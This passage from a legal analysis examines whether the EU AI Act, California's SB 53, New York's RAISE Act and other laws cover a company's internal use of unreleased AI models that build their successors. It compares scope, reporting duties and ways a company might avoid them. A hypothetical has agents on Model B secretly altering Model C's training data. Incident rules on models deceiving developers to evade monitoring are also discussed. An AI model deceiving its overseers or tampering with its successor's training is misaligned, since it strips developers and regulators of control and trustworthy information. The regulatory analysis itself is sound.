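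But the recital gives a narrower example, in which a business in the Union hires a foreign one for an activity involving AI that would count as high-risk. The foreign business processes data from the Union and sends back only the output, such as scores for loan applicants. Without the output rule, the Act would not protect people in the Union who are subject to the system's decisions. When the company sells Model C in the Union, the Act already protects its customers because the model duties apply directly.

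The wording also favours the company on balance. An agent infers its training code from its input, as the Act's definition of an AI system requires, but Model C's weights come from running that code on a large body of data. If everything that results from an agent's code counted as the agent's output, the Act would cover any foreign AI system that helped design a car or drug sold in the Union.

Treating a successor model as output would also widen the scientific research exclusion, which covers the output of research-only AI. The Commission would be unlikely to want to win the argument about territory that way. It would also gain little, because the Act would begin to cover the agents only after they had finished Model C, and then only as systems subject to few duties.

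Some of what the company sells may still be output in the ordinary sense. If the agents wrote part of an app that customers in Spain install on their phones, those customers are running code produced by an AI system. On a literal reading, Article 2(1)(c) then covers the Californian coding agent, and the company could not claim that the use was unforeseeable. But this reading would again leave Model B outside the model rules.

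### Avoiding the Act by location

A company can avoid the strongest argument that the Act covers Model B by denying its staff in the Union access to the model. This takes little more than a login rule that rejects accounts or network connections from the Union. Engineers in Dublin could keep using Model A while their colleagues in California used Model B. The company would lose some productivity in Dublin, or might move some of the work to London or Zurich.

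Keeping the agents' results out of the Union would be much harder. Engineers in different offices usually share code, and a company whose agents write much of it could not easily give the Dublin office a separate version. But the company has little reason to try, because the easier measure already removes the risk of model duties, and results that reach Dublin probably trigger only the lighter rules for AI systems.

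The login rule has to match how people work. If engineers in Dublin submit tasks through a ticketing system and agents in California carry them out, the engineers are using the agents without logging in. The same may be true if they ask colleagues in California to enter the tasks, since the European Commission does not require a deployer to have technical control. The argument that the Act applies is weaker if a Californian researcher gets past the block from a hotel in Paris. The Commission's exception for unauthorised use concerns output, but its reasoning would fit this case too.

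A written policy alone might not be enough. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm briefing written after the enforcement rules took effect in August 2026, says it is unclear how a provider can show that use in the Union was unauthorised, because other Commission guidance suggests that restrictions in usage terms may not suffice. The firm expects some companies to add technical limits. Bartylla takes a position more favourable to providers, arguing that applying the output rule is disproportionate when the provider has done everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union. A company that controls its own accounts and networks can meet that standard more easily than one that must monitor millions of customers.

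Contracts matter more when the company supplies its model to others. Under the Commission's guidelines, if another business builds a foreign model into a system and sells that system in the Union, the model's developer is normally its provider. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that the business that built the system becomes the model's provider instead if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the Union. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write such an exclusion into their contracts.

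Blocking Model A in the Union would mean giving up the European market, a large loss for a company that already has customers there. The company would lose far less by blocking Model B, which has no customers. The company can keep selling Model A in the Union and use the revenue to pay for research with a stronger model that its own staff in Dublin cannot access.

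## Commission guidance, amendment and laws that name internal use

The Commission, the EU legislature and the Court of Justice could each help settle whether the Act covers a model like Model B. The Commission can publish guidance quickly, but that guidance does not bind a court. The legislature can rewrite the exclusions if the European Parliament and the member states agree, and the Court can give a final answer only once somebody brings a case. California and New York have avoided much of the dispute by naming internal use in their statutes.

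### Guidance on the research exclusions

In December 2025 the European Commission announced eleven sets of guidelines for 2026, on subjects such as high-risk classification, transparency and serious incidents. The research exclusions are not among them. The announcement, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, acknowledged requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, and promised to make this a priority. The Commission's shorter notice of 30 January 2026, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance*, mentions the requests but not the promise.

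Neither notice mentions AI companies' research on their own models. The Commission gave no date for the guidance, and it is unclear whether a draft exists. The 2026 amendment lengthened the list of guidelines that the Act specifically requires, but did not add guidelines on the research exclusions.

Guidance written for medicine could affect AI laboratories. A drug company might build an AI system that only selects molecules for laboratory tests, and sell the resulting drug but never the system. The Commission might reasonably conclude that the system's sole purpose is scientific research, even though its results lead to a product. An AI company could then cite that example to defend its own research agents.

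The comparison would be poor because a drug must pass clinical trials and be authorised under medicines law before anyone can sell it. If agents build a general-purpose model that stays inside the company, no other product law applies. The Commission could prevent the misunderstanding by limiting its example to products that are not themselves AI.

Guidelines on the exclusions would matter because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models and, under the Court's case law, must give reasons if it departs from its own guidelines. The guidelines could explain when a company stops testing a model and starts using it, or which processes are "essential" under Recital 97. But if the Court decided that using a model internally does not count as placing it on the market, guidelines could not reverse that.

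### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment did not change either research exclusion. Its changes to Article 2 concern overlaps with other product laws and with data protection law. The most important change for research agents is the AI Office's new authority over systems that run on a model from the same company.

Under the European Union's amendment, the Office can use these powers even before it opens an investigation. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, seal rooms and question staff. However, the Office can use these powers only to enforce duties under the Act, and few of those duties apply to an agent that writes training code. One that does is in the reworded Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Office could ask how the company trained the engineers who supervise the agents, and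 it would learn something about the agents from the answer. It would have a much weaker basis for demanding the results of Model B's safety tests.

In a presentation to national officials, published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission estimated that the Office's new role would require 53 more full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other posts. These staff would also supervise AI systems on very large online platforms and search engines.

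In June 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen saw no need to update the Act for AI agents. She said the EU believes the Act already covers them because it is technology-neutral and has provisions on generative AI and risk mitigation, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The European Commission takes the same view in its FAQ.

This is correct, but an agent can be an AI system and still fall within an exclusion. Axios had raised warnings about privacy, cybersecurity and misuse, not about agents that build models. Virkkunen also gave the interview a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission thinks now.

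The Commission could not change the exclusions by itself. The Act lets it adjust some provisions, including the thresholds for systemic risk, through delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation), but not Article 2(6), Article 2(8) or the definition in Article 3(63). It can add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the existing areas, which do not include AI research. Changing the exclusions would need a new law. The 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to adoption, while a deadline for the high-risk rules was approaching.

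The amendment could be short. To cover Model B, the legislature could extend "putting into service" to general-purpose models with systemic risk and add those models to the matching part of Article 2(1)(a). It could also confirm that Article 2(8) does not cover using a finished model to develop another one. Model C's training would still be excluded, but the company would have duties for both models that carry it out.

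### How a case could reach the Court of Justice

The most direct route is to challenge a European Commission decision. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can order a provider to give it access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation. The order can cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

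Suppose the Commission orders access to Model B in January 2027. The company refuses and asks the General Court to annul the order, arguing that the Commission has no power over Model B because the company never placed it on the market. The judges would have to accept or reject the reading of Recital 97 that Apollo Research defends. The losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A fine for failing to assess Model B's risks would raise the same issue.

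In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if it finds an apparent infringement. The example in the implementing regulation is keeping a model off the market, which would have little effect on a model that is not for sale.

A case could also start in a national court. In the earlier example, agents running on Model B damage the servers of a German parts supplier. The supplier could sue for damages and argue that the company would have prevented the harm if it had met its duties under the Act. If the result depended on whether the Act covered Model B, the German court could refer that question to the Court of Justice.

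Litigation of this kind can take years, and the company's agents might build several successors in the meantime. The Commission might also prefer to avoid a case it could lose, and it can accept binding commitments from a provider instead. For example, the company might promise to report on Model B without conceding that the Act applies. The AI Office would get its information, but the law would be no clearer for anyone else.

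### What California requires on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Union's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, whether or not it releases one. The main duties on internal use apply only to large developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

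The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use is not deployment. It regulates internal use separately. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, set out what it requires of a large developer:

- The company must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
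- It must review its assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- It must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The company sends the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of several ways the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control.

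The table shows how SB 53 applies to the Californian version of the running example. This assumes that the company's revenue exceeds the threshold, that the company trained each model with more than 10^26 operations, and that Model C is a new model.

| Model | Under SB 53 | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, released on 2 March 2026 | A public report by the day of release. Confidential summaries cover the risks of its research work. | Full model duties since release |
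| B, in daily internal use since 15 September | A review before extensive internal use, then confidential summaries. No public report. | Model duties only if internal use counts as placing it on the Union market |
| C, in training since 16 November | Already a frontier model. The summaries cover it once staff use it, and a public report is due only on release. | Outside the Act until release or internal use, except perhaps for the duty to notify the Commission |

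If the company reports at the end of each quarter, its December 2026 summary would be the first to cover a full quarter in which agents were building Model C. If it kept Model C in-house in April 2027, the summaries would continue, and nobody would have to decide whether training a commercial model is an essential process.

Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 does not define "extensively". The threshold could depend on how long employees use a model, how many tasks they give it or how far they rely on the results. Model B probably meets the threshold on any of these measures, because employees use it every day. The threshold would be harder to apply if 20 engineers tried the model in September and 2,000 depended on it by December. However, it applies only to the review, and the confidential summaries are due however little the company uses the model.

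California's incident rules also cover some events that the EU AI Act probably leaves out. For example, a critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if no one is hurt. Suppose agents running on Model B secretly alter Model C's training data on 3 December, and engineers discover this on 10 December. If the deception met that description, the company would have to report it by 25 December, even though nothing had left its computers.

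Under SB 53, the state receives summaries rather than the underlying test results and has no independent way to check them. The law's whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed the altered data might not qualify. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what the Commission can fine a large company.

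### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law lacks whistleblower protection comparable to California's.

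Large developers must also register with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the registration every two years. The regulator therefore knows which companies to question. But the law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company that sold Model A there and kept Model B in California could argue that the law didn't cover Model B. It could make a similar argument in the Union if it denied its Dublin office access to Model B.

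Illinois passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, the law lists development itself as a trigger for regulation and requires annual third-party audits. Its main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The public might therefore learn of Model C only on its release, but an outside auditor could see some of the work earlier. If the audits cover internal use, they would provide the independent check that California and New York lack.

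In the commentary, Zhang Ying expects legislatures to develop a category of "quasi-provider" for companies whose models are still in training or testing. A quasi-provider might have to monitor a model's written reasoning, isolate the model behind two layers of network controls and report security incidents. These duties would suit Model C better than a provider's full duties, most of which concern customers and businesses that build on a model.

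The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, shows that a law can mention development and still fail to cover internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, every developer of a sufficiently large model would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill bans deployment without compliance only for models that leave the developer's custody. A company could use a model internally for years while ignoring the bill, unless a whistleblower exposed it.

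### Which gaps an explicit text would close

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and the federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They identified three gaps in the regulation of internal use: unclear scope, compliance checks that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. All four frameworks have each gap to some degree.

Amending the EU AI Act to name the internal use of systemic-risk models would do the most to clarify the Act's scope, because the Commission would no longer have to defend its reading of Recital 97. Some doubt would remain about when testing becomes use, as the word "extensively" in California's law shows. The EU legislature could reduce that doubt by setting a threshold, such as 30 days of use by employees who are not testing the model. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies and regulators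 could tell when it had been passed.

Systems that keep changing are harder to regulate this way. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it, connects new tools and changes its tasks throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. Model B could change in a similar way if the company let it edit training code in October, start experiments in November and approve other agents' work in December.

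If the EU AI Act clearly covered Model B, the company would have to keep its risk assessment up to date, but it would still decide which changes were material. A list of specific events that count as material would leave it less discretion. The list could sensibly include the first time a model receives permission to change its successor's training code.

A regulator needs to know a model's computing power, abilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but it often cannot demand this information until it has shown that the law applies. This problem is much worse for a laboratory that has never released anything than for the company in the running example, which the AI Office already supervises as the provider of Model A.

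California law clearly requires developers to report on internal use but gives the state no independent way to check the reports, while the Commission can inspect a model in great detail but has no undisputed right to learn that an internal model exists. An explicit duty to notify the AI Office of internal use would give the Commission much of the information it lacks, since it could then use its existing powers of access. The AI Office would still need enough specialists to understand what it received.

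### Objections to regulating research before release

The main reason to regulate internal use is that it affects what the public receives later. Kwon and Casper describe it as "upstream" of release because companies use their most capable systems to decide how the next ones will work and how soon they will arrive. They point out that American nuclear plants have inspectors on site and that drug companies submit trial plans to the regulator before and during testing. The drug comparison supports only a moderate extension of the AI Act, because companies file those plans after a chemist has made the drug but before they give it to people. By analogy, oversight would begin when employees or other systems come to depend on a model, rather than at the first training run.

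Critics can object that laboratories produce many versions of a model, and that a full risk assessment for each would waste skilled people's time. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drafted rule could hamper legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. But the Commission already treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so Model B's variants could share their documents. The company also has staff and procedures for assessing Model A. The burden would be heavier for a young laboratory with one large model and no products.

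Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an unreleased model and the methods behind it may be a company's most valuable secrets. The European Commission's outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. When a company under investigation asks to see unredacted documents from other businesses, the Commission normally shows them only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. But the Commission can require a provider to switch off logs of the Commission's access to a model where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, so a company might reasonably worry that it could not trace a leak. Confidential summaries like California's carry much less risk, and the Commission could reserve access to the weights for cases where a summary gave it reason for concern.

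The objection from scientific freedom depends on what the law would require. A duty to report on a finished model in daily use leaves researchers free to choose their questions and publish the answers. Requiring permission before a training run would interfere much more, and the Union would have to show that the requirement was proportionate under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. SB 53 does not require permission. An amendment could also leave Article 2(6) unchanged, so that safety researchers could keep making deliberately faulty models to study.

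The hardest objection to answer is that companies could relocate the work. If the new duties applied only to internal use in the Union, an American company would avoid them by keeping Model B out of its Dublin office, while Mistral AI would have to comply or move its research out of Paris. The Union would then burden its own developers the most and learn little about the others. The risk is smaller for California because so many leading laboratories are already there.

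The legislature could instead tie the duty to sales. Any company that supplied a systemic-risk model in the Union would have to report on its internal models, wherever it used them. Companies could not then avoid the duty by moving their research abroad, but some might withhold products from Europe. Apple has not launched its Siri AI in the Union, and Virkkunen told Axios that this was the company's own decision. A duty tied to sales would also not cover a laboratory abroad that sold nothing in the Union and used each model only to build the next.
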